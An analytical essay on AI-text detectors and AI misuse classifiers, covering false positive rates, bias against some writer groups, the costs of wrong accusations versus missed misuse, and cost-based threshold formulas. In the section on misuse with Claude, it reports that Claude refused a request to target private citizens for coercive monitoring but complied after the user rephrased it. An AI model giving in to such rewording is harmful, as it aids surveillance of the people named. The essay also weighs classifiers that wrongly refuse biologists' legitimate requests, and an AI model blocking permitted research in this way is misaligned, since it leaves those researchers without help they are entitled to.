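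The false positive rate stays at 1% throughout, because the threshold depends only on human text, but the probability that a flag is correct can still change. If 10% of abstracts are AI-written and everyone switches from a model the detector catches 99% of the time to one it catches 3.8% of the time, that probability falls from 92% to 30%.

An institution could add a new detector for each model. The study's pool of 23 detectors caught nearly all the AI text but also flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. A single detector trained on all 23 models flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. Pangram had only one false positive in 5,000 but missed 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites and 79.8% of Muse-Glimmer's.

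Pangram retired the version in this test on September 30, 2026, soon after the study finished using it. The University of Kentucky warns its staff that detectors' effectiveness often changes in much less than a semester. A university that certifies a detector in August may be using a different version by exam time.

### Second-language writers and other groups

An average false positive rate can hide a group whose members get flagged far more often. In a 2023 experiment, Liang and colleagues ran seven AI-text detectors on 91 essays by non-native English speakers. The detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays on average, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one detector. The same detectors were nearly perfect on essays by American eighth-graders.

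Several early detectors relied on perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. People writing in a second language often use common words and constructions, which are easier to predict. According to Schnell, Liang's team then asked ChatGPT to enrich the vocabulary of the essays, and the average false positive rate dropped to 11.6%. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reports that when ChatGPT simplified the wording of the American essays, the detectors flagged more of them.

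The 61% figure describes detectors from 2023, though people still quote it as if it described current products. Even the older studies had mixed results. Schnell cites a study in which Jiang and colleagues built detectors specifically for Graduate Record Examination essays and found no disadvantage for non-native writers.

In more recent tests, false positive rates varied widely between detectors. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 openly available detectors on 135,389 manuscripts by non-native speakers, obtained from an editing company, and on versions of the same manuscripts that native speakers had edited. On manuscripts from before ChatGPT, the false positive rate ranged from 0.0% for Binoculars to 100.0% for Log-rank.

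Log-rank's 100% may show mainly that 0.5 was a bad threshold for it, because Park and colleagues converted every detector's output to a scale from 0 to 1 and used a threshold of 0.5 throughout. Their comparison of the edited and unedited versions is more informative, because the author and content stay the same. Human editing reduced the false positive rate of a detector called MAGE from 16.7% to 7.6%, but raised that of Fast-DetectGPT from 25.2% to 31.6%. Both detectors were responding to polish as well as to authorship. The study included no commercial detectors and no manuscripts by native speakers for comparison.

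The best evidence on commercial detectors is the admissions study, which found no sign that GPTZero's false positive rate was higher for international applicants or for those who had taken an English test. Emi and Spero (2024), in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, also reported no bias against non-native speakers, but they work for the company that makes Pangram. Hadra et al. tested Turnitin and Originality in *Evaluating the Accuracy and Reliability of AI Content Detectors in Academic Contexts*. Originality did somewhat worse on texts by learners of English than on professional writing, though the difference was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.058).

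Autistic writers may also be at risk, as second-language writers are. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated*, ran about 60,000 Reddit posts through a detector that OpenAI released in 2019. It flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% of posts from general forums. When they cut every post to 300 words, the figures were 1.7% and 1.2%. The gap is small, the detector is obsolete, and the forum someone posts in is only a rough guide to whether they are autistic.

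Small gaps between groups are also hard to detect. A tester needs about 2,300 innocent essays from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false positive rates of 1% and 2%. A test on 91 essays could reveal a gap as large as the one found in 2023, but it would usually miss a doubling from 1% to 2%.

### Garland's bounds

Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, argues that some of this unfairness is mathematically unavoidable. The argument depends on the total variation distance δ between a student's writing and an AI's output. This distance is the largest difference, over all sets of possible texts, between the probability that the AI's text falls in the set and the probability that the student's does. It is 0 if the student writes exactly like the AI, and 1 if no text could come from both.

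The texts that a detector flags are one such set. The AI's text falls in it with a probability equal to the true positive rate (TPR), and the student's text with a probability equal to that student's own false positive rate (FPR). These can differ by at most δ, so:

FPR for this student ≥ TPR − δ

Now suppose that a share *q* of students are within δ of the AI. The other students' rates can't be below zero, which gives the average-case bound:

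average FPR ≥ *q* × (TPR − δ)

In Garland's example, 10% of students have writing within 0.05 of the AI's, and the detector catches 80% of AI text. The average false positive rate must then be at least 0.10 × (0.80 − 0.05), or 7.5%. At that minimum rate, a university with 10,000 honest students who each submit one essay would get about 750 false flags.

The worst-case bound applies to a university that promises every student a false positive rate of at most α. If the student closest to the AI is at distance δ*, the detector is limited to:

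TPR ≤ α + δ*

With α = 1% and δ* = 0.05, it can catch no more than 6% of AI-written work.

The proofs are correct, and they apply to any detector that sees only the finished text. Garland calls the numbers illustrative but also argues that they are plausible. We can test that against recent measurements. On the PNAS abstracts, Pangram caught 93.5% of GPT-5's rewrites with a false positive rate of at most 0.11%. Putting those figures into the average-case bound with δ = 0.05 gives *q* ≤ 0.0011 / 0.885, or about 0.12%. At most one author in 800 could have been writing that close to GPT-5, compared with one in ten in Garland's example.

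Garland's evidence for a larger share includes the 61.3% from the 2023 experiment. But a detector can miss even large differences between texts, as Garland acknowledges elsewhere in the paper. Pangram missed most of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, but a detector trained on those rewrites caught 97.4% of them at a false positive rate of 1%, so the difference was detectable.

The other support is an estimate that human writing as a whole was 0.2 to 0.4 away from GPT-3's output for short passages. Garland infers that some students could be below 0.1. However, as Garland notes in an appendix, the distance for a pool of writers can't be larger than the average of their individual distances. The average writer is therefore at least 0.2 to 0.4 from the AI, which is little evidence that many students are at 0.05.

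The bounds could still matter in a classroom. A 500-word summary of an assigned article leaves little room for personal style, so student and AI summaries probably overlap more than human and AI versions of PNAS abstracts do. The overlap also grows when the AI imitates a particular writer, and the writing of a student who polishes every essay with AI may already be very close to the AI's.

A policy can realistically cap only the average rate of false flags, over all students or over a group. A guarantee that covers every student fails if even one of them happens to write like a chatbot. The university also couldn't check such a guarantee, because certifying a 1% rate for one student would take 299 essays that the student had definitely written alone.

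### Biologists and security researchers

Garland's proof doesn't depend on the texts being essays, so it also applies to requests to a chatbot. Research biologists take the place of the students, and requests from people who want to make a weapon take the place of the AI's output. A classifier whose only input is the request must flag biologists at a rate of at least TPR − δ, where δ is now the distance between the two groups' requests.

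Suppose δ is 0.3 and the classifier catches 95% of the dangerous requests. It must then flag at least 65% of the biologists' requests. If biologists send one in every 1,000 innocent requests, these flags add only 0.065 percentage points to the overall false positive rate. The company could truthfully report a rate of 0.1% even though its product was nearly useless to biologists.

The overlap between innocent and guilty cases is likely to be worse for misuse classifiers than for essays. A malicious user can copy the way a researcher writes, and a security researcher testing a system may need the same exploit as an attacker.

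Measurement is also harder, because an archive from before 2022 contains no requests to ChatGPT, so a company can't use the date to find innocent ones. It would need requests from people whose work it had verified, and enough of them to report a separate false-positive rate for each profession. The bound applies only to the information given to the classifier, so adding the fact that an account belongs to a vaccine laboratory may help distinguish two people whose requests are identical.

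### Equal false positive rates or equal predictive values

Suppose the essay detector from the base-rate examples has the same 90% true positive rate and 1% false positive rate for two groups of 10,000 students. The only difference is that 10% of group A's essays are AI-written, compared with 2% of group B's.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written and flagged | 900 | 180 |
| Honest and flagged | 90 | 98 |
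| False positive rate | 1% | 1% |
| Positive predictive value | 91% | 65% |

Honest students in both groups are equally likely to be flagged, which seems fair. But a flagged student from group B is much more likely to be innocent than one from group A, so it seems unfair to treat their flags as equally strong evidence.

When both error rates are equal across the groups, the likelihood ratio is too, so groups with different prior odds have different predictive values. The exception is a detector with no false positives, because every flag would be correct. Any other detector can have equal false positive rates and equal predictive values only if it catches a different share of the guilty in each group. Here it would have to catch 90% in group B and only about 17% in group A, which would also be unfair.

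Equalising the predictive values by lowering group B's false positive rate, while still catching 90% of the guilty, would mean cutting that rate to 0.18%. Honest students in group A would then be more than five times as likely to be flagged as honest students in group B. Schools should probably give priority to equal false positive rates, because an honest student can't control how often classmates cheat, and those who judge the case can allow for a weaker flag by asking for more evidence.

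How much the conflict matters depends on the base rates. In the 2025 admissions cycle, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69.3% of international applicants and 38.6% of domestic ones. If those were the true rates of AI use, and a detector caught 90% of the applicants who used AI and flagged 1% of those who didn't, 0.5% of its flags on international applicants would be wrong, compared with 1.7% for domestic applicants. Both figures are small because the assumed base rates are so high. The essays from before ChatGPT gave no evidence of bias against international applicants, although someone comparing only flag counts would suspect it.

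### Separate thresholds for separate groups

Garland recommends testing a detector on confirmed human writing from each group of students and for each type of assignment, then setting separate thresholds instead of one for the whole institution. If one threshold flags 1% of honest native speakers and 5% of honest second-language writers, a flaw in the detector makes the second group five times as likely to be wrongly flagged. A higher threshold for that group would remove the difference.

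Setting different thresholds for different groups would also mean that two students could submit the same essay and only one would face an inquiry. Guilty students in the group with the higher threshold would escape detection more often, and other students might claim to belong to it. Universities would have to decide who counts as a second-language writer, a category that could include both a beginner and someone who has spoken English since the age of four. Some groupings also raise legal problems. According to the admissions study, US universities generally haven't been able to lawfully consider protected characteristics such as race in admissions since a 2023 Supreme Court decision.

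Each threshold also needs its own test. Certifying a 1% false positive rate for 20 combinations of language and subject would take at least 5,980 innocent essays, none of them flagged, and each new version of the detector would need new tests. Where the scores of innocent and harmful use overlap heavily, no threshold separates them well. For the biologists in the invented example, a classifier held to a 1% false positive rate would catch at most 31% of dangerous requests.

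Many of these objections disappear if the threshold depends on the assignment instead of the student. Everyone who writes a lab report is held to the same threshold, and nobody has to prove their background. Jabarian and Imas also found that the best threshold varies by genre. To account for differences between people, a university could use one threshold for everyone, strict enough to keep even the worst-affected group's false positive rate under the policy cap. The detector would then miss more AI-written text in every group. The increase may be small with a detector like Pangram, which gives few human texts a middling score. If a detector flags a quarter of second-language manuscripts, it would be better to change the detector.

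## What a wrong accusation costs and what missed misuse costs

To choose a threshold, an institution has to estimate the harm ratio, which is how harmful a false positive is compared with a false negative. It needs a separate ratio for each action it might take in response to a flag, because a false positive that leads to a short conversation does far less damage than one that leads to expulsion.

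### Students who did nothing wrong

An innocent student can lose marks, time and money before anyone clears them. According to The Star's *A new headache for honest students* (2025), Leigh Burrell, a student in Houston, received a zero on an assignment worth 15% of the final grade in a required writing course because the professor believed a chatbot had written it. A school can restore a mark fairly easily, but not the time a student loses waiting to be cleared. *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025) reports that the Australian Catholic University took six months to clear Madeleine, a final-year nursing student. During those months, Madeleine was applying for graduate jobs with a transcript that said "results withheld". Madeleine didn't get one, and thinks the incomplete transcript was part of the reason.

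Internal documents put that university's misconduct referrals at nearly 6,000 in 2024, about 90% of them over AI. The university calls those figures "substantially overstated", but says that it dismissed around a quarter of all referrals. (Not everyone in that quarter was innocent, since a university also has to drop cases of real misuse that it can't prove.)

Orion Newby, a freshman at Adelphi University in New York, received a zero for an essay and an order to attend a plagiarism workshop. A second offence could have meant expulsion, so the family sued. They won *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (2026) in Supreme Court, Nassau County, and CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* reports that the judge ordered the university to expunge the record. Newby's mother told Newsday that the family had spent six figures on legal costs. Few families could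 afford that. Tech & Learning's *He Was Falsely Accused of Using AI* describes another cleared student, Quarterman, who had free legal advice from relatives and doubts that an international or first-generation student would have coped without it. The same false positive therefore harms some students much more than others.

According to EdCentral, an ombudsman ruled that a university in England or Wales had to pay a student £6,000 for "severe distress" after the university mishandled an allegation about an online exam. That figure is a rough estimate of the cost of the distress alone. The case did not involve AI. The payment was for the mishandling, so a false accusation that a university deals with quickly and politely should cost less.

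### What accused students report

Researchers can rarely study accused students because misconduct cases are confidential. Amanda White and Guy Curtis surveyed 771 students at two Australian universities, and 22 said they had faced a misconduct investigation. According to UTS (2026), the University of Technology Sydney's account of the study, more than half of the 22 recalled extremely severe anxiety, at a level found in the top 2% of the general population. Half reported severe symptoms of depression. Only three were in the normal range for depression, anxiety and stress.

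The sample of 22 students is small, and they described their feelings from memory. The accusations could be of any kind of misconduct, and some of the students were presumably guilty. But innocent students probably find an investigation distressing too, so even an inquiry that clears a student is likely to do harm. The university can control part of that harm, since students reported more distress when the process dragged on. One described severe anxiety throughout a case that took about six weeks.

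In *Accused*, Gorichanaz (2023) studied 49 Reddit threads started between December 2022 and June 2023 by college students accused of using AI. About half the opening posts were neutral, and the others expressed hostility, anxiety, fear or defeat. Students said the accusation damaged their relationship with the instructor, including some who had thought the instructor trusted them. In an earlier study by Pitt and colleagues, which Gorichanaz summarises, students suspected of paying someone else to do their work described the disciplinary process as among the hardest experiences of their lives, whether or not they were guilty.

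In 38 of the 49 threads the student claimed to be innocent, and Gorichanaz concludes that 78% of the accusations were false. The data can't support that conclusion, because students with a grievance are more likely to post, and posters often advised students to "deny, deny" whether guilty or not. Tricia Bertram Gallant, who directs academic integrity at the University of California San Diego, has the opposite impression. In the Miami Herald's *Inside college AI cheating wars*, Gallant said that hundreds of students facing AI allegations had come to meetings without the attitude of someone falsely accused. That impression isn't a measurement either, since students may behave differently in front of an official. Both accounts are better evidence of how an accusation feels than of how often accusations are wrong.

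### Honest students who change how they write

Some of the harm falls on people nobody has accused. Chilling occurs when innocent people give up something useful because they fear a wrong accusation. Aldan Creo, a master's student in San Diego, lost half the marks on a mathematics assignment because the explanations seemed too detailed. Creo now makes explanations "a little bit more careless and unprofessional". Ivan Ornelas, who graduated from the same university, cut dashes and clichés from essays and wrote everything in Google Docs so the version history would show each edit. Others record their screens for hours while doing homework.

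Ailsa Ostovitz, a 17-year-old in Maryland, lost marks after a detector gave one assignment a 30.76% probability of AI use. The teacher later accepted that Ostovitz had written it. According to Michigan Public's *Teachers are using software to see if students used AI*, Ostovitz now runs all homework through several detectors and rewrites the sentences they flag, which adds about half an hour to each assignment.

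If many students did the same, the total could easily exceed the time lost to actual accusations. Suppose 1,000 honest students each submit an essay to a detector with a 1% false positive rate, and a tenth of them spend an extra half hour on precautions. Together they spend 50 hours on precautions, and the detector falsely flags about 10 essays. If the school switched to a detector with a 0.1% rate and the students stayed just as nervous, they would still spend 50 hours, though only about one essay would be falsely flagged. A better detector reduces chilling only if students hear that it is more accurate and believe it.

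Nobody has measured how many students take such precautions, but many are worried. Times Higher Education's *Fear of being flagged by AI detectors drives stress among students* (2026) reports a YouGov poll in which three-quarters of UK students who use AI said they felt stressed about being wrongly flagged. FE News' *UK Student AI Use Hits 71% as 75% Face 'AI Detector Anxiety'* (2026) gives the sample as over 2,300 students. Studiosity, which sells student support services, commissioned the poll, and some respondents may have been worried about being correctly flagged. *Group-Differentiated Discourse on Generative AI in High School Education* (2026) found the same fear in Reddit posts about high school, where students often dreaded a false positive without ever having had one.

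Some of this effort is useful. Keeping drafts takes little work and can end a case quickly, while writing worse on purpose has no such benefit. ABA Journal's *AI detection tools might not be the answer just yet* describes a law student whose school dropped an accusation after seeing documentation from the eight weeks the student spent writing the brief.

### What schools lose when they miss AI use

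When a student submits a chatbot's essay and nobody notices, it most directly harms the reliability of the grade. Dawson, Bearman and colleagues (2024), in *Validity matters more than cheating*, point out that if students cheat, nobody can be sure they have learned what the course was meant to teach. The problem is probably widespread. *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper* (Goldbach, 2026) describes research that England's higher education regulator and Advance HE published in November 2026, based on the views of 244 staff and 91 students. The research found that students can use AI to complete many unsupervised assessments to a high standard with little effort, sometimes in minutes.

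Missed misuse also harms other students. In Times Higher Education's *Universities need to 'redefine cheating' in age of AI*, Philip Newton says students are in a "no-win" situation, because they can either use AI and risk an accusation or avoid it knowing that many of their classmates won't. Undetected misuse in a hundred essays could decide who gets a scholarship, though a single case barely changes anyone else's position.

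A student who cheats may also learn less. In a survey by the research organisation RAND, nearly 7 in 10 middle and high school students feared that using AI for schoolwork was eroding their critical thinking (Prothero, 2026, *Students Are Worried That AI Will Hurt Their Critical Thinking Skills*). This finding reflects worry about AI use in general, including permitted use, and doesn't measure lost learning.

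The harm an unearned credential can do depends on what it lets someone do. A nurse who never learned to calculate doses is more likely to hurt someone than a sociology graduate who never wrote a first-year essay. But a false accusation can also harm nursing students more, as it may have harmed Madeleine, so the greater danger doesn't automatically justify a lower threshold for them.

### Users who lose an account

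On November 28, 2026, a developer called Noah posted a screenshot of a disabled Google account. Antigravity, Google's AI coding app, had required an identity check, and Google disabled the account while Noah was trying to complete it. Millions of people saw the post. Many developers took it as proof that using Google's AI could make them lose their email, their photos and access to every service they log into through Google.

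A second complaint spread alongside it. Google froze Ed Andersen's whole payments account after Andersen tried to pay for fried chicken with an Android phone. The freeze stopped Andersen's advertising income, which in turn led YouTube to suspend Andersen's channel from the programme that pays creators. Andersen never claimed to have lost the whole Google account, but that distinction disappeared as Tim Sweeney and Elon Musk shared the story.

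Google restored Noah's account within a day. On November 30 it called the suspension "a mistake on our part" and said that Noah's use of AI had played no role. *A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026) explains that the error came from systems that look for hijacked accounts. Google added that its standard response to misuse of Gemini or Antigravity is to warn the user, then disable only that service. It also promised to let more people recover suspended accounts by text message.

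This case shows how much the harm depends on what else is attached to an account, although it wasn't a false positive from an AI misuse classifier. Losing a coding tool is an inconvenience if a rival product is available, but losing an email address can also mean losing the ability to reset passwords for other accounts. The case also made some developers wary of Google's models. The programmer Steve Yegge said it would be months before he considered one again, and other developers suggested trying Gemini only from a throwaway account.

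Google had imposed a narrower block in February 2026 on people who were using Antigravity through other companies' tools. Techzine's *Google intervenes in heavy use of Antigravity and Gemini* reports that their other Google services kept working, but that paying customers complained about unclear rules and the lack of warning. Google later let everyone back in, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). One user on Google's developer forum, in *Paying customer blocked by automated False Positive (Antigravity/Gemini CLI)*, described waiting weeks for an appeal while Google kept charging the monthly fee.

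An AI company can also cut off a whole organisation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report published in September, describes a ban on 16 accounts and their associated organisations, which Anthropic linked to Iranian security agencies. That ban looks justified, but another case in the report shows how an innocent organisation could be banned. Criminals stole a company's API key, the code that lets its software use an AI model, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A flag on that traffic would have been correct, but closing the company's account would have punished a victim. Cancelling the stolen key would stop the attack with far less harm to the company.

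### What misusers did with Claude

The September report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Some of them did serious harm:

- Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for data theft and extortion, took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records. At an airline they got into systems holding tens of millions of passenger records.
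- A group that Anthropic linked to Russian espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, and stole over 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority.
- Users linked to Chinese local security services produced guidance that named 10 private citizens for "control", which included coercive questioning and close monitoring. Claude refused at first, but gave in when the user rephrased the request.
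- One subscriber, probably a consultant to Mali's intelligence service, used Claude to build a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards.

Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable and says they aren't typical of misuse. Few of the 11.4 million accounts it banned in the first half of 2026 could have belonged to spies. An ordinary scammer who goes undetected might cheat one person out of a few hundred dollars, or fail to cheat anyone.

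In a study of 832 accounts banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic found that technical skill no longer separates high-risk actors from low-risk ones. The two groups differ instead in orchestration, or how well they get AI to carry out a whole operation. A company that reserved its strictest thresholds for expert-sounding requests would miss some of the most dangerous users.

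### How a few disasters can dominate the average

Suppose banning an innocent user does $1,000 of harm and a typical missed misuser does $100. The cost ratio is then 10. Now suppose a small share of missed misusers do $10 million of harm each.

| Share who do $10 million of harm | Average harm per missed misuser | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | $100 | 10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,100 | 0.9 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10,100 | 0.1 |

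In the bottom row, one person in 1,000 accounts for 99% of the harm. The cost ratio falls a hundredfold from the top row to the bottom because of a number that nobody can measure accurately. False accusations have extreme cases too, as the Newbys' legal bill shows, but each one mostly harms a single person and their family, whereas a biological attack could kill thousands.

It makes sense for a company to set a separate ratio for each kind of misuse, based on how harmful a wrong accusation is compared with a missed case. If it can separate spam from requests that might help someone make a weapon, it can use a ratio near 10 for spam and a tiny one for weapons. With one ratio for both, it would end up banning people who write slightly suspicious marketing emails because it fears a rare disaster.

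### Whose losses count

A wrongly banned user bears most of the cost of the ban, while the victims of a missed scammer are usually strangers to the company. Suppose a wrong ban costs the user $2,000 in lost work and the company $200 in lost profit. A missed scammer costs strangers $1,000 and the company $500 in complaints. If the company counts only its own losses, the ratio of wrong-ban losses to missed-scammer losses is 200 / 500, or 0.4, and the company will ban people readily. Counting everyone's losses raises the ratio to 2,200 / 1,500, or about 1.5.

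Wrong accusations and missed misuse can both harm honest university students, so these students are reasonable people to ask about the ratio of the first harm to the second. *AI 'double-edged sword' increases anxiety among students* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that Australian students in a YouGov survey of more than 1,200 people worried about both groundless accusations and unfair competition for grades. Many people also think it's worse for a university to punish an innocent student than to fail to stop a guilty one, even when the losses are equal. Counting the harm of wrongful punishment double would double the ratio.

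### Misuse that would happen anyway

The harm from a false negative is only the harm that acting would have prevented. Mali's surveillance platform runs on local AI models, so banning its developer ended the engineering help from Claude but didn't switch the platform off. An earlier ban might have prevented much more. OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account months before the attack, but the ban didn't prevent it.

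Suppose a wrong ban does $1,000 of harm and a missed misuser does $10,000. If a ban would prevent all of that $10,000, the cost ratio is 0.1. If nine in ten misusers would carry on with another provider, a ban prevents only $1,000 on average and the ratio rises to 1. But innocent users can switch too, and if switching saved them nine-tenths of their loss, the ratio would return to 0.1.

Catching someone can also prevent harm elsewhere. Anthropic shares what it learns with authorities and other companies where appropriate, so a miss does more harm than one company can see in its own records. In schools, a later check often limits the damage from a miss. A student who used AI for an essay but must still pass a supervised exam gains less from going undetected than one whose whole grade depends on coursework.

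### Ratios for particular actions

The alternative to a severe penalty is usually a milder one. A university that decides against expelling a guilty student can still give a zero, so the false negative causes only the extra harm that expulsion would have prevented. That harm is often small, but expelling an innocent student instead of giving a zero does great extra harm.

When the penalty is a zero on an assignment, a wrongly accused student loses marks they earned, and a guilty student who escapes keeps marks they didn't earn. Counting only marks, the ratio of harm from a wrong accusation to harm from a missed case is about 1. Distress, a disciplinary record, chilling effects and the special wrong of punishing the innocent all raise the ratio. The ratios below are judgements based on the evidence above, and someone could reasonably defend figures several times higher or lower.

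| Action | What an innocent person loses | What a miss costs | Possible cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to a student | An hour and some anxiety | An unearned mark | 1 |
| Zero on an assignment | An earned mark, a clean record, perhaps months of distress | An unearned mark | 10 |
| Expulsion | A degree and years of work | The student stays, with a lesser penalty | 100 or more |
| Refusing a request for marketing emails that might be spam | A few minutes | Some unwanted email | 1 to 10 |
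| Refusing a request that might help make a biological weapon | Minutes or hours of research | A tiny chance of many deaths | Below 0.01 |
| Closing an account with one AI service | Days of work, until they switch | Harm until the misuser switches | 1 to 10 |
| Also closing linked email and payment accounts | Income, messages, access to other services | Little beyond what closing the AI account prevents | 100 or more |

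For biological weapons, the ratio of the cost of a wrong refusal to the cost of a missed dangerous request depends almost entirely on the chance that the miss leads to disaster. If a wrong refusal costs a biologist $50 of time, and a miss has a one-in-a-million chance of leading to $10 billion of harm, the miss costs $10,000 on average and the ratio is 0.005. If the chance is one in a billion, the miss costs $10 on average and the ratio is 5.

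## Calculating a threshold from the costs of the two errors

Once an institution has estimated how harmful each error is, it can calculate how probable guilt must be before it acts. Write *p* for the probability that the person is guilty, C_FP for the harm of a false positive and C_FN for the harm of a false negative. Acting is a mistake only if the person is innocent, so its expected harm is (1 − *p*) × C_FP. Doing nothing is a mistake only if the person is guilty, so its expected harm is *p* × C_FN. Acting does less harm on average when:

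*p* × C_FN > (1 − *p*) × C_FP

Solving for *p* gives the threshold:

*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Doubling both harms changes nothing, because only the cost ratio matters. If that ratio is *r*, the threshold is *r* / (1 + *r*).

The law professor John Kaplan proposed this rule for trials in 1968. As Ligertwood describes it in *The Uncertainty of Proof*, the jury should convict only if the probability of guilt is above 1 / (1 + Dg/Di), where Di is the "disutility" of convicting an innocent person and Dg is that of acquitting a guilty one. The threshold is 10/11, or about 91%, for a juror who thinks a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, and 50% for one who thinks they are equally bad.

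Here is what the rule gives for some of the rough cost ratios estimated earlier, with an extreme case added at the bottom.

| Action | Cost ratio | Act if guilt is more probable than |
|---|---|---|
| Expulsion | 100 | 99% |
| Zero on an assignment | 10 | 91% |
| Closing an account with one AI service | 1 to 10 | 50% to 91% |
| Talking to a student | 1 | 50% |
| Refusing a request that might help make a biological weapon | 0.005 | 0.5% |
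| Refusing a request when a block costs 1 and a missed catastrophe costs 100,000 | 0.00001 | 0.001% |

Given the costs in the bottom row, a company could rationally block a request that was 99.9% likely to be harmless without banning the sender. If blocking already stops the dangerous requests, a ban prevents little further harm, which raises the cost ratio for a ban.

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the example of a bank making this kind of decision about card payments. Refusing a fraudulent payment gains the bank $20, and refusing a legitimate one loses it $20 because the customer is annoyed. Approving a legitimate payment earns 2% of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $20 payment if the chance of fraud is above 34%, but a $1,000 payment if it is above 4%.

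### The evidence required at a given base rate

In odds form, the rule is that the posterior odds of guilt must be greater than *r*. The posterior odds are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, so with a base rate of *b*, the evidence is strong enough when:

likelihood ratio > *r* × (1 − *b*) / *b*

*Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules* (Kaplow, 2013) derives the same formula for decisions such as licensing a nuclear plant. (Kaplow and Kaplan are different people.) In one of its examples, an activity is 80% likely to be harmful before anyone looks at the evidence, but the harm from wrongly prohibiting it would be 100 times the benefit of rightly prohibiting it. Prohibiting it is then justified only if the evidence has a likelihood ratio above 25. A ratio of 10 isn't enough, even though it would make the activity about 98% likely to be harmful.

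The essay detector from the base-rate examples has a likelihood ratio of 90. If 10% of essays are AI-written, a penalty with a cost ratio of 10 requires a likelihood ratio of 90, so a flag is exactly at the threshold. If 1% are AI-written, the required ratio is 990, far above the detector's 90.

When a miss is extremely harmful, the formula can lead the company to act without any evidence. With a cost ratio of 0.00001 and one dangerous request in every 10,000, the required likelihood ratio is about 0.1, so the company would block every request unless something about it made danger at least ten times less likely. A result like this is a good reason to check the inputs. The cost of 100,000 was for a missed catastrophe, and most missed requests don't lead to one. If one in 1,000 does, the average miss costs 100, the probability threshold rises to about 1%, and the required likelihood ratio rises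 to about 100.

### Turning the likelihood ratio into a score

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a classifier's true positive rate against its false positive rate at every threshold. Lowering the threshold moves the classifier up and to the right along the curve. The slope of each stretch is the likelihood ratio for the scores in that stretch, so the best threshold is where the slope drops to *r* × (1 − *b*) / *b*. These are the slopes for the invented university.

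| Score | Share of misuse cases | Share of innocent cases | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90–100 | 40% | 0.2% | 180 |
| 80–89 | 25% | 0.7% | 37.5 |
| 70–79 | 15% | 1.1% | 13.5 |
| 60–69 | 9% | 1.7% | 5.4 |
| 50–59 | 5% | 3.3% | 1.5 |

At a base rate of 10%, the required likelihood ratio is 9*r*. A conversation with the student (*r* = 1) requires a ratio of 9, so the score threshold should be 70. A zero on the assignment (*r* = 10) requires a ratio of 90, so the score threshold should be 90. Expulsion (*r* = 100) requires a ratio of 900, which no score reaches.

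The university would do better not to flag essays scoring from 60 to 69, because only 38% of them broke the rules, which is below the 50% needed for a conversation. With a threshold of 60, 73% of all flags would be correct, but that average is misleading because the higher-scoring essays raise it.

### When the base rate changes

The next table gives the best threshold for the same detector at three base rates.

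| Cost ratio | 1% misuse | 10% misuse | 50% misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 70 | 50 | 30 |
| 1 | 90 | 70 | 50 |
| 10 | Never act on the score alone | 90 | 70 |

Suppose the university gives a zero to every essay that the detector scores at 90 or more, and misuse then falls from 10% of essays to 1%. Among 1,000 essays, the same detector now catches about 4 rule-breakers and flags 2.2 innocent students, so only 65% of the zeros are deserved. If a missed cheat counts as 1 unit of harm and a wrong penalty as 10, the policy did 80 units of harm before misuse fell, compared with 100 for giving no zeros. It now does 28 units (6 from misses and 22 from wrong penalties), compared with 10 for giving no zeros.

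### Calibration

If the score were calibrated, an institution could skip these steps and compare it directly with 91%. A score is calibrated if 90% of the texts that score 0.9 are AI-written, 60% of those that score 0.6 are, and so on. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) prove that the best threshold on a calibrated score is the cost of a false positive divided by the sum of the costs of a false positive and a false negative, which is Kaplan's rule.

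Many detectors are far from calibrated. In Jabarian and Imas's tests, RoBERTa gave a score of at least 0.9 to 90% of the human passages and to between 95% and 99% of the AI passages. In a collection with equal numbers of each, only about 52% of the texts with such a score would be AI-written.

A badly calibrated classifier can still be useful if it ranks cases correctly. Elkan notes that naive Bayes, a common type of classifier, tends to give probabilities too close to 0 or 1 but usually gets the ranking right. The remedy is to choose a threshold by testing several on cases where the truth is known. Flores and colleagues point out that this amounts to recalibrating the score.

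Calibration also depends on the base rate, and Elkan proved the general formula for the correction. If a detector is calibrated on a collection that is half AI-written, a score must be 98.9% to indicate a 91% probability in a class where 10% of essays are AI-written, and 99.9% where 1% are. This assumes that only the proportion of AI-written essays has changed, not what either kind of essay looks like.

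### What the usual default assumes

Researchers often avoid stating any costs by choosing the threshold that maximises the true positive rate minus the false positive rate (Youden's index). Jabarian and Imas used it for their main comparison. *CrisisFake* (2026), a benchmark for detecting AI-written text about disasters, uses it alongside caps of 5% and 1% on the false positive rate.

The index seems neutral, and its inventor wrote in 1950 that it treats the two errors as equally undesirable. But Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, shows that this is true only when the base rate is 50%. The index reaches its maximum where the slope of the ROC curve is 1, and setting *r* × (1 − *b*) / *b* equal to 1 gives:

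*r* = *b* / (1 − *b*)

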